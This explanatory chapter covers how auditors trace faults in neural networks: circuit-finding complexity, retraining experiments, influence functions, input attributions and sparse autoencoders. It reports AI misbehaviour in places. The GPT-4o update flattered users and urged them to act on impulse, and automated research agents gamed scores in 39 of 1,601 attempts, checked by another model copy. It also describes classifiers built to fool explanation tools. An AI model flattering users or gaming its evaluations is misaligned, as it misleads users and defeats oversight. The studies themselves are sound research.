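Depth also makes a difference, but the table doesn't show it because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues found the difference with a finer measure that treats the number of permitted changes separately from the size of the network. The smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, if an unproved assumption holds and the weights do not have too many digits.

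### Searching inside the network

All these questions concern a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who study the inside of networks often look for a circuit, a small group of neurons that accounts for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how much computation finding circuits takes in multilayer perceptrons.

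It is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output for one input when all the other neurons are removed. If the circuit has to work for every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and five kinds of approximation also fail, including methods that would always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

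The bank's two-neuron network shows why a circuit that works for some inputs may mislead. With h₂ removed, the network still gives the correct output for files with one late payment or none, so a researcher who tested only such files would conclude that h₂ plays no part. But for a file with two late payments, it outputs 2 instead of 0. Adolfi and colleagues think the difference between the two versions of the question partly explains why some published circuits seemed faithful in tests but failed on other inputs.

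They also found tasks that a computer can do quickly. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. The circuit may include any number of unnecessary neurons. A computer can find one by removing neurons one after another until the output changes. Another task is to find neurons that respond strongly to every example in one group and weakly to every example in another.

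*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced a search method that removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the model's behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues expect this method to be good at finding circuits with superfluous parts, but not at finding the smallest circuits. The 2023 paper also reports that none of the three search methods it examined identified both inputs of the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), which is 1 if x or y is on. When both are on, switching off either one alone changes nothing. Similarly, the loan tree that stopped at an applicant's missed payments did not show her low income.

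*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proved that, for a general model of neural circuits, finding the smallest circuit of a certain kind is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The same holds for finding a circuit whose size is within a certain factor of the smallest, where the factor grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

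An auditor might stop trying to understand the network's internals and instead test it on examples until she is certain that it computes the right function. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) studied the smallest number of examples needed to prove a network correct. For networks of simple threshold units with at least two layers, they showed that adding a single unit can make this number grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They proved a similar result for Transformers, the design behind most language models. Accepting a small error rate doesn't solve the problem, because a network with 64 yes-or-no features that is wrong for 1% of all combinations is wrong for about 180 quadrillion of them.

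### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness result means that, assuming the usual conjectures, no method is fast for every model of a given type. Questions about a particular bank's network may still be quick to answer, because the proofs rely on networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and training on loan records may produce something more regular. Adolfi and colleagues consider it possible that trained networks have an internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Existing search methods often produce circuits that conflict with each other or do not reproduce the network's behaviour.

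The results also concern exact answers for models that grow without limit. A computer can easily answer an NP-complete question about a loan tree with ten features, since there are only 1,024 sets of features to consider. It can also quickly count the completions in a decision tree with 100,000 nodes, though the tree is too large for any loan officer to read through. Barceló and colleagues do not offer their measure as the correct definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer to people.

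In practice, it may be enough to ask which small sets of changes would reverse a decision, since a refused applicant has little use for a list of 30 changes. If a network has 64 yes-or-no features, there are 43,744 ways to change one, two or three of them, and a computer can try them all.

A guarantee takes more computation. Suppose the bank tells her that three features made the refusal certain, whatever the rest of her application contained. The other 61 features have about 2.3 quintillion combinations, and a single exception would make the statement false. Programs for solving logical puzzles can sometimes rule out that many cases without checking each one. Adolfi and colleagues suggest such programs for some of their NP-complete questions, but we can't tell from the theory whether they would succeed on this bank's network.

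## Tracing an error to the training

An auditor who cannot interpret a network's weights can still search its training for the cause of an error. She can change something about the training, retrain the network and see whether the error goes away. If retraining would take too long, she can try to estimate the result.

### Changing one thing and retraining

In its strict form, trial and error means changing one thing, retraining the model and checking for the error. The change can be to the data, such as a batch of loan records, to the training goal, or to a setting, such as the number of passes over the data. This is a causal experiment, because if two training runs differ in only one respect and only one of the models makes the error, that difference is responsible. Bench-Capon confirmed the cause of the fault in his benefit networks this way by retraining them on better-chosen ineligible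 cases, which corrected much of it.

A change can remove an error without correcting its cause. The applicant whose five missed payments were a typing error had a default probability of 0.62. If the bank had raised its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.65, she would have received her loan, but the wrong number would still be on file.

The most obvious limit is computing time. If a network takes an hour to train, retraining it without each of 20,000 records in turn takes 20,000 hours, or more than two years on one computer. An auditor could instead remove half of the records, retrain to see which half contains the cause, and repeat with that half, which takes about 15 runs. But this works only if a single record caused the error, and a model trained on half the data may differ from the original in many other ways.

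Random variation between training runs makes it harder to find the cause of an error. Training programs usually draw the starting weights and the order of the examples from a random number generator, and a number called the seed determines its output. Suppose a network wrongly refuses an applicant a loan in 70% of training runs on the same records and grants it in the other 30%, depending on the seed. A change that has no effect will then appear to fix the error in 30% of runs. An auditor who tries ten such changes, with one run each, has a 97% chance of at least one apparent success, so she needs several runs of each version. If the error never appears in ten runs without a particular batch of records, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce that result only about six times in a million.

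Causes can also interact. Suppose two loan offices both marked down applicants from one district, and either office's records are enough to teach a network the pattern. Removing one office's records leaves the error in place, so an auditor who tests each office separately may conclude that neither is a cause. If the error occurs only when both offices' records are present, removing either set eliminates it, and each office appears to be the only cause. Ten suspected causes have 1,024 combinations, so testing them all with five random seeds each takes 5,120 training runs.

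### Running the same model twice

Comparing two runs is easiest if repeating a run without changes gives the same result every time. Large models often give different results even when nobody retrains them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a language model with downloadable weights. The researchers set the model to always choose the most probable next token (a word or word fragment), which in theory removes any randomness. They received 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

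The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order of additions depends partly on how many requests there are, so a user's reply can depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers used routines that keep the same order for any number of requests, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these routines increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

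*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses. In models that reason in writing before they answer, a tiny rounding difference early on can change the rest of the reasoning. A bank that wants to rerun a contested refusal by such a model therefore has to record the hardware and software as well as the weights.

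To repeat the training exactly, engineers must also fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. According to Thinking Machines, the result of one calculation common in training language models can still vary between runs, because many processor cores add to the same total in whatever order they finish. One widely used version of the calculation avoids this but needs 40% more arithmetic.

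Even if an experiment is perfectly repeatable, its result may hold for only one seed. The perceptron trained on two defaulters predicted default for an applicant with a short time in the job only if borrower A's record came first. Removing A's record in that order changes the prediction to repayment, so the record caused the prediction, but removing it in the other order changes nothing. An auditor needs the original order to find out what A's record did to the bank's actual model, and has to try several orders to find out what such records generally do.

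### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, researchers argued in public about how much their field relied on trial and error. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht had won an award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. In the award talk, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy," according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017). MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) quotes an article by the journalist Matthew Hutson, which reports Rahimi's complaint that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others don't, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one network design over another. François Chollet, also at Google, added that people rely on "folklore and magic spells".

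Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, found the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous. He believed researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that their training would succeed, even though they worked well in practice.

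LeCun did not dispute that theory lagged behind practice. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let people communicate what they had learned, and he suspected that LeCun was good at building networks because he had run more experiments than almost anyone. The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert later made the same comparison, calling AI a form of alchemy. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reports that LeCun again disagreed and defended engineering against critics who expect too much of theory.

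LeCun's examples are a good argument for using networks before anyone has a complete theory of them, but they are less helpful to an engineer who has to decide what to change in a faulty network. Rahimi's request fits her situation better, and she can still use trial and error. A recipe that worked once may have worked only because of the seed, but if she changes one thing at a time and repeats each run with several seeds, she can pass on a result that others can check.

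### Estimating retraining without the retraining

Statisticians have long been able to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss as small as possible. An example's loss measures how far the model's result is from the known outcome. Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average, and removing an example means lowering its weight to zero. An influence function gives the rate at which the trained model changes as the weight begins to change. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

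Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to modern machine learning. Let z be a training example and t a new case, such as an applicant whom the model wrongly refused. If one removes z, then

estimated change in the loss on t = (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on z would rise if that parameter increased. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have large gradients.
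- **∇L(t)** is the gradient of the loss on the new case. The small ᵀ means that one multiplies it entry by entry with the result of the other two terms and adds up the products.
- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average loss over all training examples curves as the parameters move. The inverse converts the pull of one example into a shift of the parameters. The shift is large in directions where the other examples put up little resistance.

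Four past borrowers are enough to see how the estimate works. Write 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, and suppose that the outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ, the default rate that it predicts for everyone. With a loss of ½(outcome − θ)², training sets θ to the mean, 0.25. The gradient for a borrower is θ minus the outcome, which is −0.75 for the defaulter, and the Hessian is 1. The last two terms of the formula, divided by n, give the estimated change in the parameter:

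(1/4) × 1 × (−0.75) = −0.1875

If the bank actually removes the defaulter and retrains, the mean of the remaining values, 0, 0 and 0, is 0, a change of −0.25. The estimate falls short because the rate rises from 0.75 at the original weight to 1.33 at zero weight. For a mean of n values, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 10,000 borrowers it would be 99.99% of the true change.

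The full formula can mispredict the loss on a new case. For a borrower who repays, the loss falls from 0.031 to 0 when the bank removes the defaulter. The formula multiplies −0.1875 by this borrower's gradient of 0.25 and predicts a fall of 0.047, which would give an impossible negative loss. It overshoots because it follows a straight line where the real loss flattens out.

In larger models, the main difficulty is the size of the Hessian. For a network with 793 parameters, it has 628,849 entries, and for one with eight billion it would have 64 quintillion. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of its inverse and a gradient in many smaller steps, each of which takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

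The inverse of the Hessian may also not exist. If a model has two identical features, such as the two records of late payment, many pairs of weights give the same average loss, so the loss doesn't determine how far each weight should shift. Researchers solve this by damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian and keeps the parameters close to their present values.

### Four children in a hospital dataset

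Koh and Liang tested whether their estimates could expose faulty training data. They used the records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals to predict who would be readmitted. The patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang then removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been. A logistic regression trained on the altered data misclassified many children in the test set.

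A person could read all of the model's weights, but they did not reveal the fault. Of the 127 features, 14 had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. Ranking the training patients by their estimated influence did reveal it. For a randomly chosen child whom the model had misclassified, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients in the ranking, so an auditor could look up four records instead of 20,000. However, the researchers had planted the fault themselves, and it was very concentrated. If thousands of records each contribute a little to an error, a short list will not contain the cause.

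In another experiment, Koh and Liang gave 10% of the emails in a spam dataset the wrong label. They found the wrong labels faster by checking the most influential emails first than by checking those with the highest loss or checking at random. They also showed that a change to the training data can cause an error even if a person cannot see the change. For 57% of the test images that a network had correctly classified as dogs or fish, they could reverse the result by making such a change to one of the 1,800 training images.

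### What the estimates measure in deep networks

For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They also tried a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, for which the formula's mathematical assumptions did not hold. The correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

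*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The estimates were highly imprecise on ImageNet, a very large collection of images. Their quality also depended on the training settings and the choice of test image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the estimates were reasonable answers to a different question. They divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

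| Source of the mismatch | What happens |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The estimate begins from the trained weights, while retraining begins from random ones and may end up with a different solution. |
| Damping | The added constant holds the parameters near their present values. |
| Unfinished training | Engineers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the model even if no example is missing. |
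| Straight line | The formula ignores that the rate of change varies, as with the four borrowers. |
| Approximate inverse | The computer does not calculate the Hessian's inverse exactly. |

The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in every task. The other two, which are errors in the ordinary sense, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The first part was absent for Koh and Liang's small network because they continued training from the existing weights after removing an image.

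According to Bae and colleagues, the formula approximates how the present network would change if one example were removed while its other predictions were kept much as they are. This is still useful for finding wrong labels, and it is arguably better than retraining in one respect, because a comparison with a retrained network mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of longer training. But a refused applicant who blames a biased batch of records wants to know what the bank's model would have been without them. Anyone who answers her with an influence estimate needs a reason to think that it also answers that question in this case.

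### Data attribution in 2025 and 2026

Data attribution is the wider search for the training examples behind a result. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) made the estimates far more accurate by following the training itself. Training is a long series of small updates, and an example affects the model through the updates that use it. Their method works backwards from the last update to the first and calculates how a slight change in each example's weight would have passed through the later updates to the final result. This gives the exact rate at which the result changes with each example's weight, without a Hessian or damping.

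To test MAGIC, the researchers removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and repeated this with many different selections. They then compared the order of the predicted losses with the order of the actual ones. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. For an image classifier, MAGIC reached 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they trained further on examples of instructions and answers, MAGIC reached 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

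For one test case, the calculation takes three to five times as long as training the model, which took 15 minutes for the image classifier. It covers every training example at once, so an auditor with 20,000 records investigating one wrong refusal would avoid almost all of the 20,000 retraining runs. But each further refusal needs another calculation, so a hundred refusals would take as long as 300 to 500 training runs.

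The method has to fix the seed and the order of the data, so its estimates apply to a single model. It also requires that small changes in the weights of the examples have smooth effects on the result, which many standard training procedures do not guarantee. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then nobody can trace the influence of the data used in those steps. The predictions become less accurate when the researchers remove as much as 20% of the data.

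Because MAGIC adds up the effects of single examples, it can miss interactions between them. In the two-office loan example, removing either office's records alone changes nothing, so the estimate for each may be close to zero, although removing both would correct the error. *GRASP* (2026) describes a method that accounts for interactions. This method ranked the results of retraining on different selections of data much better than methods that ignore interactions. The test models had only 50 million parameters, because the researchers had to retrain a model for every selection.

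Retraining remains the standard for judging estimates of influence, but it takes so much computation that the tests are small. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked a new method by removing the 20, 50 or 100 most influential examples and retraining from scratch, but only for four test texts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduced a benchmark that keeps the training procedure the same and changes one property of the data at a time.

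Some tools search for matching text instead of measuring influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of a language model's training data for passages that match parts of its output word for word. It uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each one. A computer can search this index by repeatedly halving the range left to check, so a trillion entries take about 40 steps.

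A training passage identical to the output may not have influenced it, and a search for identical wording can miss passages that did. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than the rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but scored about 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens because every new name interrupts the match. The scale has 100 points, and scores are higher when the true source is ranked nearer the top.

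Word-for-word matches with training text seldom occur in a classifier's decision, which is the part that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a language model's moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision.

By 2026, engineers no longer had to retrain a model to trace an error to its training data. MAGIC gives good predictions for models that engineers can practically train several times. For the largest language models, estimates are much harder to check, and a list of influential examples is at best a list of possible causes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's advantage over other ways of choosing training data is that it provides explanations. It adds that the examples that most influenced a model in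 the past are not necessarily the ones it should learn from next.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to repair a fault of uncertain origin in GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. It began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

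Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May listed several changes in the update, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but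 had no evidence that it did so generally.

In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI suspected that changes that had each looked beneficial individually had made the model more sycophantic when combined. The company usually tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them, which can miss this kind of fault. Suppose three changes each make a model two points more sycophantic on some scale, and testers only notice a difference of five or more. All three changes pass, but together they add six points.

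Returning to the old version stopped the harm but did not identify the cause. The old version had given more balanced replies, so the cause had to lie in what had changed between the two versions, but several things had changed. OpenAI could have retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, then without the memory change, and then without both. Neither statement reports such an experiment. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible cause because it is known to favour agreeable replies, but the statements do not establish that it was responsible.

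### Trial and error by machines

By 2026 AI systems could run such a search for repairs themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults of small language models, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a training method and wrote a program for it. The program trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, a separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total.

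The search improved the models on all ten faults. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human proposal. The 28 humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea, but they could not test or improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck has probably inflated it. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of repeated testing than of who has better ideas.

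A search like this favors anything that raises the score, so the researchers had to choose the score carefully. They used three to five tests for each fault. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests. For each test, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the new model had closed, then took the geometric mean of the shares. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 0.33, but its geometric mean is 0.

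The researchers also guarded against false success. They rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents, and the leading method improved the hidden score for all ten faults. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Before each training run, another copy of Claude checked that the agent's program did not use test questions or copy a stronger model's answers. Agents also had to describe each method before they saw its result, so they could not invent a justification afterwards.

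Despite these precautions, the researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these repeats reached the top three for its fault, but none of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and could do so only by choosing training data. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% in simulated conversations that tested for all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training.

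The agents trained the finished model further until it behaved better, without needing to find out which of its original training data had made it sycophantic or deceptive. That may be enough for a company that only wants a better model, but an auditor who has to establish whether a lender's old records were biased learns little from knowing that later training can hide the effect.

The agents also depend on someone having noticed the fault and built good tests for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard for people to judge, automated work could look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents detect. Chen and colleagues limit their results to faults that existing tests can measure, and note that without such tests the agents have nothing to improve on. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its pre-release tests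 did not yet cover sycophancy.

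## Explaining a network's result by its inputs, its parts and its own words

Retraining shows what a network would have done if it had been trained differently, but a refused applicant may want to know what the present network did with her application. Researchers have tried to answer this by scoring the inputs, interpreting the neurons and, for language models, reading the reasoning the model writes before answering. Each of these explanations can be true without identifying the cause of an error.

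### Scores for the inputs

The simplest explanation of an image classifier's result is a saliency map. A program calculates, for each pixel, how fast the score of the chosen class would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then highlights the pixels with the largest effects. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, makes many altered copies of an input and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, and the copies most like the original count most in the fit.

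Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularised in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, measure how much each feature of a case moves a model's output from its average. A program reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. For example, the two-neuron network flags files in which the bank's record of late payment disagrees with the credit agency's. If all four kinds of file are equally common, its average output is 0.5. For a file with a late payment in the bank's record only, the output is 1. Revealing either record first leaves the expected output at 0.5, and revealing the other raises it to 1. Each record therefore adds 0 in one order and 0.5 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

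The weighted sum 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, where x₁ is the bank's record and x₂ is the agency's, has the same two Shapley values as the network for this file. But if only the agency has recorded a late payment, the sum gives 0 and the network gives 1. The values are correct for both models, so an auditor who saw only the values could not tell which model she had.

Such scores can still help her find a mistake in the input. If she looked at the scores for the applicant whose missed payments a clerk had mistyped as 5, missed payments would rank highest, and she would check that entry first. The scores can also reveal a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the class in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its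 results, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause. After they also saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A convincing saliency map may have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method that draws crisp outlines, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. These outlines follow the edges in the image, and a program that only detects edges, without using a network, produces similar pictures.

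Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, though. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps pass it easily, because noise also changes from one network to the next. They added that neurons with large outputs in the lower layers tend to remain important after the upper layers are randomized, so one should expect the maps to look somewhat alike.

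Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a problem closer to an auditor's in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks that demonstrably relied on a planted signal, such as a tag on an X-ray or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals like blur that do not occupy a visible spot. Some also pointed to the signal in networks that did not rely on it. The snow behind the wolves was an easier case, since anyone can see snow and guess that it has nothing to do with being a wolf.

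Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for model types as flexible as neural networks, scores from complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing at whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. A method is complete if its scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, when two models are added together, their scores add up too. Shapley values have both properties.

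A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose that two models predict the risk of default from income alone, and that the five incomes are equally common:

| Income | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Risk in model B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both models have an average risk of 0.4. An applicant with an income of 3 has a risk of 0.6 under either model, so a complete method has to give her income a score of 0.2 for both. If the bank refuses everyone with a risk above 0.5, a raise to 4 would get her the loan under model A but increase her risk under model B. Running the model once more with an income of 4 shows whether the raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues found that for a well-defined question, running the model repeatedly can do better than more elaborate methods.

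A lender could also deceive an auditor who relies on these scores. LIME and common ways of estimating Shapley values run the model on artificial cases, which often differ from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that recognise artificial cases and decide them by an irrelevant feature, but decide real cases by race. The explanations then ranked the irrelevant feature as the most important.

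### Neurons with several jobs

Even a faithful input score leaves out what happens between the input and the output. Researchers can inspect every neuron's arithmetic, but failures remain hard to diagnose, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* noted in 2023. An obvious first step is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for what they have in common.

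Many neurons seemed to have no single role. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to explain. In a project at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%.

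The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more internal features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. Suppose a loan network has to record three rare facts with two neurons, whose outputs may be negative:

| Fact about the applicant | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Income from abroad | −0.5 | −0.87 |

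A later neuron can test for a fact by multiplying the two outputs by the numbers in that fact's row and adding the products. For an applicant with only a bankruptcy, the bankruptcy test gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which the non-linear step turns into zero. The scheme works as long as the facts rarely occur together. An applicant with a bankruptcy and a guarantor produces the outputs 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests for those two facts each give about 0.5 instead of 1. Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would see a positive output for bankruptcies and a negative one for two unrelated facts.

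If a network has more features than neurons (superposition), some neurons must take part in several features (polysemanticity). But a network with plenty of neurons could also have polysemantic neurons if it spreads each feature over many of them. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore poor evidence for superposition, a point that became important in 2026.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

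If features are superposed, one has to separate them before reading them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that attempts this. Let x be the list of outputs at some point in the original network. The autoencoder computes

f = max(0, Ax + a) and x̂ = Bf + b,

where f is a much longer list than x. Training adjusts the tables A and B and the constants a and b to make

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

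small. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises activity in f, with λ setting the balance between them. The result is a list in which most entries are zero for any given input, and researchers treat each entry as a candidate internal feature. Anthropic's work of 2023 split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language.

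Researchers can then trace how earlier features activate later ones, and so describe a circuit in terms of features instead of neurons. This has revealed the cause of at least one kind of error. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku make it decline to answer by default, while others, active for familiar names, suppress this default. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written. The features for a familiar name had suppressed the refusal, even though the model lacked the information to answer. When the researchers switched on such features for Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the model invented facts about him. However, they reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

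An autoencoder also loses information, and an error that arises in the part it fails to rebuild will not appear among the features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders into a language model usually lowered its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Tracing circuits may require inserting several autoencoders at once. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts of Stanford complains that training autoencoders is more art than science and that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models.

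Common scores for autoencoders measure how well they rebuild x and how well a short description predicts each feature's activity. As with the saliency maps, the results can look good even when the model's weights are random. A language model with random weights turns the word "loan" into arbitrary numbers, but they are much the same each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "loan". The feature's description is correct, but it reflects nothing the model learned in training. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learning, but an average score doesn't show which ones, so an auditor needs to run the same analysis on an untrained copy.

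### Networks built with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be less tangled from the start. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models in which almost all weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they then removed as many parts as they could while the model could still do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

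A person can check the whole of one circuit, which determines whether quoted text in program code should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later step uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end.

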